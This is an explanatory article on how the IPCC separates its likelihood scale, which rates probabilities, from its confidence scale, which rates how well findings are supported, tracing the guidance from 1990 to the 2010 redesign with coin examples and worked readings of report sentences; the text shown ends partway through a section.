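# Separate Likelihood and Confidence Scales in IPCC Uncertainty Language

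## Two questions about a finding: how probable it is, and how well supported

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Its authors attach set phrases from two separate scales to their conclusions. One rates how probable something is. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. The other rates how well the research supports a conclusion, in phrases such as "medium confidence". Experts who assess other subjects for governments, such as the risks of artificial intelligence, face the same two questions about their findings and have to decide whether to answer them the same way.

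### The IPCC and its reports

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC counts 195 member governments. However, the United States announced on 7 January 2026 that it was leaving, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

The IPCC produces assessments, which are reports for governments in which appointed experts judge what the published research shows. It does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, and thousands of other experts comment on the drafts. A "finding" is a single conclusion in an assessment, and authors attach their uncertainty terms to findings.

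IPCC authors work in three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science: how much the planet has warmed, why, and what further warming to expect. Working Group II covers what climate change does to people and ecosystems and how they can adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, the ways of limiting climate change. A full Assessment Report generally has four parts, one from each group and a Synthesis Report that draws them together (IPCC, 2024). The groups handle very different material. A physicist with temperature records and climate models can often calculate a probability, but an author reviewing studies of whether a policy worked often cannot, and would have little to report on a scale made only of probabilities.

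The IPCC is in its seventh round of reports. Drafting is well under way, but governments have failed to agree on when to publish at six meetings in a row. They are split over whether all three Working Group reports must appear before a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). On 4 December 2026 they settled a budget for 2027 and put off talks on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

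Each Working Group report comes with a summary for policymakers. The authors draft it, and then government delegates go through it line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on every sentence. Governments "accept" the longer underlying chapters as a whole, without debating the wording (IPCC, 2024). Any change to the summary has to stay consistent with those chapters.

The meaning of individual words matters because a dispute over a single adverb can delay the proceedings. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in an academic volume on the IPCC, recounts how Saudi Arabia objected in 2021 to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on warming. The delegates eventually agreed on a sentence that named the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system".

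### Two coins

Suppose there are two coins. The first is known to be fair because someone has tossed it a hundred times and got fifty heads. The second may be bent or weighted in any way, and nobody has ever tossed it. What is each coin's probability of landing heads if tossed now?

The probability of heads is 50% for the first coin, and its record supports that figure. The second coin has no record, but nothing favours heads over tails, so 50% looks like the only even-handed answer there too. Both coins get the same number, although only the first coin's number is based on evidence. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

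The difference shows up as soon as somebody tosses the coins. Assume that, before the first toss, every possible bias of the second coin seems equally probable. The standard rule for learning from evidence then gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of tosses so far and h the number that came up heads. If the second coin lands heads once, its probability of heads jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. Apply the same formula to the first coin, with its fifty heads in a hundred tosses, and one more head moves it from 50% to 52/103, or about 50.5%. After ten heads in a row the second coin would stand at 92% and the first at about 54%. (If the first coin's fairness were beyond all doubt, its figure would not move at all.)

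Someone who has to bet on the next toss and cares only about the average payoff has no reason to treat the coins differently. Someone who can wait or pay for a test does, because a few trial tosses would reveal a lot about the second coin, while a few more would reveal almost nothing new about the first. Similarly, a government that reads "50%" in a report would like to know whether next year's research could change the figure to 90%.

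The economist John Maynard Keynes described the distinction in 1921. He observed that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds to the amount of evidence behind it, which he called the "weight" of the argument. Philosophers disagree about how best to represent weight. Some assign both coins a probability of 0.5 and represent the difference by how far each number would move in response to new evidence. Others describe the second coin by a set of probabilities, here the full range from 0 to 1, because the evidence does not single out one value.

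The evidence can also be strong when the probability is low. A fair coin will land heads ten times in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, or 0.1% of the time. The case for calling this event very improbable is extremely strong. It would be wrong to say that an expert has "low confidence" here, because the expert is highly confident that the event will almost certainly not happen.

On the same assumption as before, the probability of ten heads in a row from the unexamined coin is 1/11, or about 9%, because the coin might be heavily weighted towards heads. Two coins with identical odds on a single toss can therefore differ by a factor of more than ninety on a run of ten. Ignorance about the coin makes the extreme outcomes much more probable. This is a problem for anyone who plans around a middle estimate, since the worst damage often comes from extreme outcomes. *Uncertainty* notes that levees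 built for the middle of the range of sea-level projections are very different from levees built for the top of it.

### Likelihood, confidence, evidence and agreement

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, wrote the definitions that the IPCC still uses. Four terms matter most:

- **Likelihood** is a scale of words that stand for ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 66 to 100%.
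- **Confidence** is a rating of how valid a finding is, in five steps from "very low" to "very high", with no numbers behind them.
- **Evidence** is the type, amount, quality and consistency of the support for a finding, which authors rate as limited, medium or robust.
- **Agreement** is the degree to which the sources or experts concur on the finding, which authors rate as low, medium or high.

Authors weigh evidence and agreement together to set a level of confidence. Agreement matters because a judgement can be evenly balanced when the evidence conflicts, as well as when it is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a variation on the coin example in which two equally reliable witnesses have examined the coin, and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. The listener has plenty of testimony but is still at even odds. When evidence is missing,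 somebody should collect data, but when it conflicts, somebody should find out why the witnesses disagree. The ratings for evidence and agreement overlap, because consistency is one of the things that authors consider when they rate evidence. A conflict between studies can therefore count against a finding under both headings.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not", the term for a probability of 33 to 66%, when they mean that they do not know. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report that and give no probability. The phrase would therefore fit the first coin but not the unexamined one.

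Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". A reader who takes "medium confidence" to mean a probability of about 50% conflates the two scales by treating a confidence rating as a probability. Readers also conflate them when they let one scale change how they read the other.

### Why the scales do not separate chance from ignorance

Statisticians and risk analysts often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. Studying a fair coin for longer, for example, will not help anyone predict how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. Someone who doesn't know whether a coin is biased could find out by tossing it enough times.

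The IPCC's likelihood scale does not simply measure chance, nor does its confidence scale simply measure ignorance.

In 2007, Working Group I used the likelihood scale when it concluded that most of the warming since the mid-20th century was "very likely" due to the observed increase in greenhouse gases from human activity. The warming had already happened, and greenhouse gases either had or had not caused most of it. The probability therefore measured the authors' uncertainty about the cause, not randomness in the outcome.

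The same report contains a less obvious case, in its ranges for future warming under each emissions scenario. Several kinds of model each gave their own range, and there was no formal procedure for merging them. The report instead used judgement to set the range at 40% below to 60% above the average of the main climate models, and rated it "likely" that warming would fall inside. Although "likely" looks like the output of a calculation, it applies to a range that people chose.

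The IPCC's rules explicitly allow this. A likelihood may rest on statistics, models, or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to consider "structural uncertainty", which comes from an incomplete understanding of a system or from rival theories of how it works, and they warn that experts tend to underestimate it. An author who follows this advice accounts for this ignorance in the likelihood before assigning any confidence rating.

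Some likelihoods do partly reflect chance. *Uncertainty* reports that at the 2021 approval session, Germany asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface, when this could be stated as fact. The authors replied that the climate's internal variability can be high in the near term or at low levels of warming. The same scale therefore expresses mostly chance in one finding and only ignorance in another, and readers cannot tell which from the likelihood term alone.

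Confidence is also a poor match for the type of uncertainty it is supposed to represent. Experts can have very high confidence in a finding about pure chance, as with the fair coin. They can also rate their confidence in a finding that has no stated probability, such as a conclusion that a certain policy reduced emissions. And since confidence depends partly on agreement, it reflects what a group thinks as well as what it knows, and a group can agree on something false. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that author teams tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, and they suggest that members write down their own estimates before the discussion starts.

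Suppose that authors call an outcome "likely" and add "medium confidence". They may already have allowed for the gaps in their knowledge when they chose "likely". If so, a reader who lowers the 66% a little because of the "medium confidence" rating is counting those gaps twice.

### Why the words need fixed definitions

In ordinary speech, "likely" has no agreed value. One person uses it for anything better than even odds, while another reserves it for eight or nine chances in ten. Mastrandrea and colleagues point IPCC authors to evidence that people read the same probability word differently depending on how serious the outcome would be. Usage also varies between academic disciplines and languages, and an IPCC report has hundreds of authors from many countries, who write for governments that will argue over the result.

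The IPCC uses calibrated language, meaning uncertainty words with fixed, published definitions. "Likely", for example, stands for the same probability range wherever an author uses it as a rating. This differs from the usual statistical sense, in which a weather forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and establishing that takes a track record. Calibrated language in the IPCC's sense does not imply that findings rated "likely" have come true at the expected rate.

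A definition also cannot show that an author chose the right word. The IPCC relies on the traceable account for that. This is a passage in the chapter where the authors describe the evidence and agreement behind a finding and explain how they chose the rating. A delegate who doubts a "high confidence" rating in the summary can look up the passage and see which studies the authors relied on.

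## 1990 to 2007: two scales that both meant probability

According to its Fourth Assessment Report (IPCC, 2007), the IPCC's 1988 mandate began with identifying uncertainties and gaps in what scientists knew about climate change. But for more than a decade, IPCC authors had no common words for reporting them.

In the First Assessment Report (1990), Working Group I sorted its summary findings under headings that showed how certain the authors were. *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports* (Mastrandrea and Mach, 2011) reports that a few of its chapters also attached levels of confidence to their conclusions. These levels were words without numbers. In the Second Assessment Report (1995), most Working Group II chapters rated their findings similarly, while Working Group I only discussed why a consistent framework would be useful.

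In its 2001 report, the IPCC's Working Group II explained that "uncertainty" can mean anything from near-certainty to an informed guess, so a slight disagreement can look like a dispute about fundamentals if scientists don't make clear what they mean by it.

### The first guidance paper

The climate researchers Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report. They wanted to improve how author teams reach judgements and to standardise the words for reporting them. *Describing Scientific Uncertainties in Climate Change to Support Analysis of Risk* (Manning, Petit and colleagues, 2004) summarises the procedure in seven steps. Authors first identify the most important uncertainties, collect the ranges in the literature, decide how precise they can be, and describe the spread of possible values. They then rate the state of the science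 in standard terms and write a traceable account. The seventh step, a formal method for eliciting expert judgement, is optional.

Moss and Schneider defined five levels of confidence, each with a range of probability:

| Level | Range |
|---|---|
| Very high confidence | above 95% |
| High confidence | 67 to 95% |
| Medium confidence | 33 to 67% |
| Low confidence | 5 to 33% |
| Very low confidence | below 5% |

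These definitions depart from ordinary speech. Someone who says they have "very low confidence" in a claim usually means that they have little idea whether it is true. On this scale, they would mean that it is almost certainly false, which is the same as having very high confidence in its opposite. The scale also cannot express ignorance. The claim that a coin will land heads would get "medium confidence" whether the coin was known to be fair or had never been examined.

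Moss and Schneider also proposed a separate set of descriptors that could distinguish findings with the same probability but different support. Authors rated the amount of evidence and the level of agreement as high or low, which gave four combinations. They called a finding "well established" if both were high, "established but incomplete" if only agreement was high, "competing explanations" if only the amount of evidence was high, and "speculative" if both were low.

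It was less clear when to use the four terms. Manning and colleagues describe them as a fallback for subjects too poorly understood to put a number on. Mastrandrea and Mach point out that Moss and Schneider called them a "supplement" to the numerical scale, so that authors could explain a confidence rating. An author who treated them as a fallback would publish either a probability or a description of the evidence, but not both.

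### The Third Assessment Report

In 2001 the three Working Groups each went their own way. Working Group I replaced the five levels with a seven-term likelihood scale, which Albritton, Allen and colleagues (2001), in *Summary for Policymakers*, set out in a footnote:

| Term | Chance that a result is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | 90 to 99% |
| Likely | 66 to 90% |
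| Medium likelihood | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 10 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 1 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

The group mainly wanted a stronger term at the top of the scale, because some of its findings rested on very large sets of observations and Moss and Schneider's highest level started at 95%. Using the new scale, Albritton and colleagues called it "very likely" that the 1990s were the warmest decade since instrumental records began in 1861. They called it only "likely" that the 1990s were the warmest decade in the Northern Hemisphere for a thousand years, a finding based on tree rings, corals and ice cores.

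However, the same footnote introduced the seven terms as "judgmental estimates of confidence", so the IPCC's first likelihood scale was defined as a confidence scale.

Working Group I also rated its "level of scientific understanding" of each factor that warms or cools the planet, from high for the main greenhouse gases to very low for mineral dust. This index had no numbers and came closer to measuring the strength of the evidence than either probability scale did.

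Working Group II kept Moss and Schneider's five levels. Its authors mostly used them to express how well they understood something but sometimes, according to Manning and colleagues, as a stand-in for the probability of an outcome. Working Group III used no calibrated language.

The same probability could now carry different labels. At 92%, a finding was "very likely" for Working Group I but had only "high confidence" for Working Group II. At 97%, it was still "very likely" for the first group but had "very high confidence" for the second. The IPCC (2007) later judged that each group had been consistent internally but not with the other. *Uncertainty* is more critical, and describes authors adapting the guidance chapter by chapter to suit the literature they were assessing.

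### The Maynooth workshop

In May 2004, 79 experts met in Maynooth, Ireland, to work out what the next report should do differently. They strongly supported giving each term a single meaning across all three Working Groups. They also wanted to separate likelihood, the chance of a defined outcome, from confidence, the degree to which scientists believed their models and analyses were accurate.

Satellite temperature records showed why the difference mattered. Newer analyses of the same satellite data had produced warming trends that differed by more than their stated margins of error. The choice of method evidently affected the results more than measurement errors did, and Working Group I had not explicitly considered uncertainty from that choice in 2001. A probability calculated from a single analysis would have understated the uncertainty.

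Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and several colleagues brought another example. They took two statements from Working Group I's 2001 summary that both carried the term "likely":

- Human activity will warm the planet by 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade over the next few decades, under one particular emissions scenario.
- Greenhouse warming will make rainfall in the Asian summer monsoon more variable.

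The warming estimate rested on measurements of past warming and on the conservation of energy, and Allen and colleagues did not expect better models to overturn it. The monsoon statement rested on agreement among the climate models of the day, and the next generation of models could raise or lower its probability. A government would gain little by waiting for better science on the warming rate but might gain a lot by waiting for it on the monsoon. Calling both statements "likely" hid this difference, much as "50%" hides the difference between the two coins. Allen and colleagues therefore wanted the next report to state a confidence level as well as a likelihood.

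Some of the other participants were not convinced. The group that discussed communication warned that giving both ratings for the same issue might confuse readers, but its members did not agree on what to do. Some of them thought one flexible scale should be enough for everybody. People who had written the 2001 report also complained that a "medium confidence" band running from 33% to 67% was too broad to be useful.

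### The 2005 guidance note

The IPCC (2005) issued a four-page guidance note in July 2005 for the authors of the Fourth Assessment Report. It contains three sets of terms. The first describes the amount of evidence, from "limited" to "much", and the level of agreement, from "low" to "high". The other two are the confidence and likelihood scales, here side by side:

| Confidence term | Chance of being correct | Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
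|---|---|---|---|
| | | Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very high confidence | at least 9 out of 10 | Very likely | above 90% |
| High confidence | about 8 out of 10 | Likely | above 66% |
| Medium confidence | about 5 out of 10 | About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Low confidence | about 2 out of 10 | Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very low confidence | less than 1 out of 10 | Very unlikely | below 10% |
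| | | Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

The IPCC had changed both scales. Confidence levels were now mostly approximate values instead of ranges, which made it unclear which level applied to a 65% chance. The likelihood terms now overlapped, so a "very likely" outcome was also "likely". Authors were to treat the boundaries as fuzzy, to save "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern, and not to use the middle of the likelihood scale to express a lack of knowledge.

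The two scales had different definitions. Confidence was the experts' judgement that "a model, an analysis or a statement" was correct, and likelihood was the probability of a well-defined outcome. This distinction makes sense for a model, because whether a crop model is sound is a different question from whether harvests will fall. But most findings in an IPCC summary are statements, and for a statement the distinction disappears, because the chance that "harvests will fall" is correct is the same as the chance that harvests will fall.

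Working Group I explained in 2007 how it meant the two scales to fit together. It wrote that one could have high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to come up heads. The confidence applies to the stated probability, so under the note's definitions there is about an 80% chance that the probability of heads lies between 33% and 66%. Few readers would work that out for themselves, and many findings did not fit this pattern.

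One sentence in Working Group II's 2007 summary used both scales. It said that carbon uptake by land ecosystems was "likely to peak before mid-century and then weaken or even reverse", which would amplify climate change, and it was marked "high confidence". A reader could reasonably take the sentence to give at least three different probabilities for the peak.

One reading is that "high confidence" describes the analysis behind the word "likely". Suppose the analysis has an 8 in 10 chance of being right and, if right, puts the probability of the peak at 66%, the bottom of the "likely" range. This contributes 0.8 × 0.66, or about 53 percentage points. If the analysis is wrong, the probability of the peak could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which adds between 0 and 20 points. The overall probability is between 53% and 73%, so the peak may not qualify as "likely".

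Another reading is that both terms rate the same claim, so the peak has a probability of about 80% and "likely" adds nothing. Or "high confidence" may apply only to the last part of the sentence, the claim that weaker uptake would amplify climate change. Readers can't tell from the sentence which meaning the authors intended.

### What the Working Groups did in 2007

Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood. It said, for instance, that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. Working Group II relied mainly on confidence, although it also used the other scales. Working Group III used neither likelihood nor confidence and rated its findings only by agreement and evidence. For example, it gave "high agreement, much evidence" to the conclusion that emissions would keep growing for decades under existing policies. It argued that research on human choices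 did not lend itself to numerical ratings.

Much of this division reflected the material. Working Group I had large sets of model runs from which to estimate probabilities, while Working Group II had to combine model results with other kinds of evidence. But Mastrandrea and Mach also found that Working Groups I and II had used the two scales in at least four different ways:

- Some authors kept the scales apart, as the IPCC intended.
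- Some gave only a likelihood, but had already adjusted it for their doubts about the models.
- Some put both terms in one sentence.
- Some treated the terms as interchangeable.

The adjusted likelihoods matter most, since they include the report's "very likely" finding on the cause of recent warming. The chapter team started with statistical results and then lowered the likelihood to allow for uncertainties the studies had left out, but did not specify by how much. Another team with the same results could have reported the higher likelihood with a lower confidence rating. Readers who saw "very likely" in two chapters therefore could not assume that both teams had adjusted the likelihood in the same way.

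There is also good evidence that the two scales were used interchangeably. In its summary, Working Group II gave "very high confidence" to the finding that coasts would face increasing risks from climate change and sea-level rise. In the longer technical summary of the same report, it rated the finding both "very likely" and "very high confidence". Working Group I's chapter on regional climate included a table whose "confidence" scale mixed terms from both lists. Even Working Group III, which had avoided numbers altogether, once described its level of agreement as expressing a "subjective probability".

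Mastrandrea and Mach blame the guidance for much of this. The IPCC had defined both scales as probabilities and linked them, since nobody would base a likelihood on a model they thought was wrong. But the IPCC had not told authors how to show that link.

### Making precision match understanding

*Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) argued that better instructions would not solve the problem. It was a response to Allen and colleagues' proposal to give each finding a likelihood and then a confidence level.

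If a forecaster said that rain tomorrow was extremely likely but had very low confidence in that statement, listeners would reasonably ask how someone who understands the weather so poorly could be nearly certain of rain. Kandlikar and colleagues conclude that a likelihood already contains a level of confidence, and that a probability close to 0 or 100% implies a high one. They expected authors to notice the contradiction and avoid low-confidence ratings, which would leave poorly understood subjects out of the reports, although these may be the ones that governments most need to hear about. The IPCC's instruction to save "low confidence" for areas of major concern also discouraged authors from using that rating.

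The argument works if a likelihood is the authors' final judgement after they have allowed for every doubt, but it is weaker if a likelihood is only what the models produce. In that case, authors can coherently report a 99% likelihood from models they don't trust, but this leaves the reader without a probability to use.

An extreme probability does not always require good evidence either. If every bias of the unexamined coin is equally probable, as before, the chance of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses is 1 in 101. That is just low enough to count as "exceptionally unlikely", even though nobody knows anything about the coin. Any very specific outcome is improbable when there are many alternatives. Kandlikar and colleagues' rule therefore holds for forecasts like the one for rain, but not in general.

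Kandlikar and colleagues also criticized Working Group I's 2001 chart of the factors that warm or cool the planet. The chart gave a range for each factor, but Working Group I warned that the ranges had no statistical basis and rated its understanding of most factors as "very low". An analyst could not tell what such a range meant or how much to discount it. Kandlikar's group thought it better to print no range when the science could not support one.

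They proposed a ladder instead. Authors start at the top, with the most precise kind of statement, and step down until they reach one that they can defend:

1. **Full probability distribution.** Authors give the probability of every possible value and justify the shape of the curve.
2. **Bounds.** They give a range that should turn out to be wrong about one time in ten.
3. **First-order estimate.** They give a rough size, perhaps only to the nearest factor of ten.
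4. **Expected sign or trend.** They state whether a quantity will rise or fall, and why the opposite is less plausible.
5. **Ambiguous sign or trend.** They set out the arguments for a rise and for a fall.
6. **Effective ignorance.** They state that they know too little to offer a plausible argument either way.

On this ladder, the warming effect of greenhouse gases gets a full probability distribution. The effect of sulphate particles might get bounds, or only a statement that they cool the planet. Mineral dust probably belongs under "ambiguous sign", because published estimates include both warming and cooling. A quantity that scientists understand well but cannot predict also belongs there, rather than under "effective ignorance", because they can still give good arguments on both sides.

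Kandlikar and colleagues also applied the ladder to Allen's two examples. They placed the warming rate near the top and the monsoon under "ambiguous sign", because models disagreed about whether the region would get more or less rain. The monsoon result is not quite a fair test, because they left off the statement's last word, "variability", and so assessed a claim about the amount of rain rather than how much it varies.

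The IPCC's 2005 note included a version of the ladder in reverse order. It merged the two lowest rungs into one, for cases where the direction of change is ambiguous or the issue is "not amenable to prediction", and added a rung for the probability of a single event. But it kept the two scales that Kandlikar and colleagues had wanted to avoid combining, and attached them to the rungs. Authors who could give only a trend or a rough size could add a confidence level, those with a range could use either scale, and those with a probability for an event could use likelihood terms. A team could therefore report that it knew only the direction of a change and still attach a confidence of "about 8 out of 10" to it.

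Understanding Uncertainty, a website about probability and risk, credits Risbey and Kandlikar with the approach behind the note. They repeated their objection to the paired scales in 2007, and attributed part of the difficulty to scientists understanding some quantities in a climate assessment better than others.

The ladder has a drawback, which Kandlikar and colleagues acknowledge. Governments want comparable findings, and a probability curve for one risk is hard to compare with "we do not know" for another. The ladder also has no fixed threshold between an expected trend and an ambiguous one. Its designers left out a number because authors who use those rungs cannot justify one, and asked them to explain their reasoning in writing instead.

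In 2007, Working Group I used different levels of precision for different parts of the range of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It judged climate sensitivity "likely" to be between 2 and 4.5°C and "very unlikely" to be below 1.5°C. It gave no probability for values well above 4.5°C, saying only that they "cannot be excluded", a phrase from neither scale, and that models with higher sensitivity matched observations less well. This was probably the honest choice given the limits of the data and the physics, but it left planners without a number for the most dangerous part of the range.

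The confidence scale kept its chances out of ten until 2010, when the IPCC removed them after an external review.

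## The 2010 redesign and its rules, step by step

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the chair of the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The 2007 report had come under sustained criticism, most famously for a passage about Himalayan glaciers. Working Group II had written that the likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high", which is not a term on the likelihood scale. In the next sentence, it projected that they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in that year. A reviewer of the draft had pointed out the contradiction, but the authors did not change the text.

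The InterAcademy Council appointed a committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University. Its report, *Climate change assessments*, came out on 30 August 2010 and has a full chapter on uncertainty.

### What the reviewers criticised

The reviewers' main complaint was that authors had given high ratings to statements too vague to be wrong. In one of their examples, Working Group II had written that in Central and Eastern Europe "summer precipitation is projected to decrease, causing higher water stress". It added that heatwaves would endanger health, forests would become less productive and peatland would burn more often. Working Group II rated the whole passage "high confidence", which then meant about 8 chances in 10, but gave no dates, emissions scenario or assumption about how people would adapt. The reviewers remarked that such an imprecise statement could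 well have an 80% chance of being true under some set of circumstances. Allowing authors to rate such statements therefore encourages vague writing, because it is the easiest way to earn a high rating.

Another finding looked more precise but was almost impossible to refute. Working Group II had "high confidence" that in some African countries "yields from rain-fed agriculture could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". Because of "could" and "up to", even a fall of 2% would satisfy it. The finding also rested on a few unpublished studies. The reviewers thought that "high confidence" hid this weakness, which a rating of evidence and agreement would have exposed.

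The reviewers also doubted that the IPCC needed separate scales for confidence and likelihood. They wrote that one could have very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes (a chance of 1 in 36, or about 3%), but that one could just say it is extremely unlikely. The dice example makes this argument look stronger than it is, because everybody knows the odds. For a result about the Asian monsoon, which the next generation of models might overturn, a reader needs to know how solid the probability is. The reviewers answered that ratings of evidence and agreement could supply that information, so a likelihood scale would be enough for the probabilities.

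The committee made six recommendations about uncertainty. The heads of the Working Groups answered them in an annex to their new guidance, the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*:

| Recommendation | The IPCC's answer |
|---|---|
| Every Working Group should rate evidence and agreement in its summaries, and add probabilities where appropriate. | Authors must base every key finding on an evaluation of evidence and agreement. |
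| Chapter authors should give a traceable account of how they chose their ratings. | Authors must do so for every key finding. |
| Authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and state the basis. | Authors should give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. |
| Authors should not use the confidence scale to put probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. | The confidence scale no longer has numbers. |
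| The likelihood scale should appear in numbers as well as words. | Reports will show the definitions more often, and authors should give more exact figures when they can. |
| Authors should use formal expert elicitation for key results where practical. | The guidance encourages it "when appropriate". |

Some of these responses fall short of what the reviewers requested. Authors must evaluate evidence and agreement, but they can leave the ratings out of the summary if they give a confidence level instead. The reviewers had also wanted "66 to 100%" printed next to the word "likely", because readers interpret the words so differently without the numbers, but the response was only to show the definitions more often.

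The redesign started before the review came out. The heads of the Working Groups met on 6 and 7 July 2010 at Jasper Ridge, a research station in California. According to the IPCC, they aimed to distinguish the scales more clearly and get all three groups to apply them consistently. In October, governments meeting in Busan, South Korea, welcomed the review (IPCC, *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session*, 2010) and urged authors to use the new guidance, which the drafters finished in November.

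### Rating evidence and agreement

The core of the four-page guidance is a sequence of three judgements. Authors first rate the evidence and agreement behind a finding, then decide whether they can state a level of confidence, and finally whether they can also support a probability.

In 2005 the IPCC told authors to consider only the amount of evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues added its type, quality and consistency. Types of evidence include data, models, theory, mechanistic understanding and expert judgement. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence are consistent, so three studies with different methods may be stronger evidence than ten that reuse the same data.

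Agreement means agreement across the scientific community, not just within the team that writes the chapter. The drafters added this clarification in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011), which also distinguishes agreement from consistency. For example, five weak studies may report the same result, which makes the evidence consistent, while specialists who distrust the method still dispute the conclusion.

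Three ratings for evidence and three for agreement make a grid of nine combinations. The cells below show what authors may publish in each case:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or a probability, if possible |
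| **Low agreement** | Ratings of evidence and agreement only | No explicit rule | Confidence or a probability, if possible |

Where the table has "if possible", authors who cannot state a confidence level publish only the two ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". The 2010 rules do not cover three of the nine combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement. In their 2011 article, the drafters advised authors to state a confidence level in these cases whenever they can.

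Authors also have to write the traceable account at this stage. They may use it to explain which standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled different lines of evidence and what they had to assume. Each key finding at the front of a chapter refers to the section that contains its account. The reviewers had complained that nobody could tell whose judgements the 2007 ratings reflected or how the authors had reached them. Authors can set out their reasoning in a traceable account, but they do not have to record who disagreed.

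Authors can state a finding as fact, without using either scale, when the evidence is overwhelming. Working Group I had already done this in 2007, when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

### From the grid to a confidence level

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It generally rises towards the corner of the grid where evidence is robust and agreement is high, but no formula converts a position on the grid into a confidence level. Given medium evidence and high agreement, one team could choose "medium confidence" and another "high confidence", and both would be following the rules.

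Under the rule that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", low confidence in a claim no longer implies high confidence in its opposite, as it did on the earlier numerical scales. If the evidence about future storms in some region is poor, authors can have low confidence that storms will become more frequent and also low confidence that they will not. However, readers can no longer translate "medium confidence" into a probability.

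Confidence in this sense also differs from the "95% confidence" statisticians attach to an interval, which describes how often their method would produce an interval containing the true value.

The IPCC kept its instruction to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern, and authors who use these levels must explain why. This rule removes most weakly supported findings before readers see them, so the findings in a summary are not a fair sample of what the authors considered.

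### From confidence to a likelihood

If authors can support a probability, they may translate it into words from the likelihood scale. It has seven standard terms, and authors may also use three extra ones that Working Group I had introduced in 2007 without any basis in the guidance:

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% | Standard |
| Extremely likely | 95 to 100% | Extra |
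| Very likely | 90 to 100% | Standard |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | Standard |
| More likely than not | above 50%, up to 100% | Extra |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% | Standard |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | Standard |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | Standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0 to 5% | Extra |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% | Standard |

When authors have enough information, the drafters prefer that they give an exact range, such as "90–95%", or a full probability distribution instead of a likelihood term.

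Most of the ranges are nested, as they were in 2005, so "likely" includes "very likely" and "virtually certain". "Likely" means "at least 66%", not "somewhere around 75%", and the term alone does not rule out 97%. However, authors are supposed to choose the most informative term they can support, so in practice "likely" suggests that they could not support "very likely", which starts at 90%, although the definition of "likely" sets no such upper limit.

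The InterAcademy Council's reviewers had objected to overlapping terms, because an outcome with a probability of 55% is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". The IPCC kept the overlap. Both terms are accurate, but two teams with identical results could choose different ones and leave readers with different impressions.

Most findings carry a term from only one of the scales. If authors give a likelihood, they may leave out the confidence level as long as it is "high" or "very high". A reader who finds "very likely" on its own can therefore infer that the authors had at least high confidence in the finding. "High confidence" without a likelihood may mean that the authors had no probability to report, or that they had one and left it out, since giving it is optional.

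This arrangement is largely in line with the objection Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai raised in 2005 to pairing an extreme likelihood with very low confidence. Under the new rules, authors with very low confidence should normally not give a likelihood.

The IPCC was not entirely clear about how strict this rule is. The guidance states that confidence "should be" high or very high when authors assign a likelihood, and in the annex the heads of the Working Groups wrote that authors should assign one "only" in that case. But in 2011 Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote that authors may sometimes give a probability despite lower confidence, for instance when they understand some parts of a topic better than others. They then have to print the confidence level too, as in "likely (medium confidence)".

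### Why "about as likely as not" cannot mean "we don't know"

"About as likely as not" means a probability between 33 and 66%. This range excludes probabilities such as 10% and 90%, which a team that knows nothing about the outcome has no evidence to rule out.

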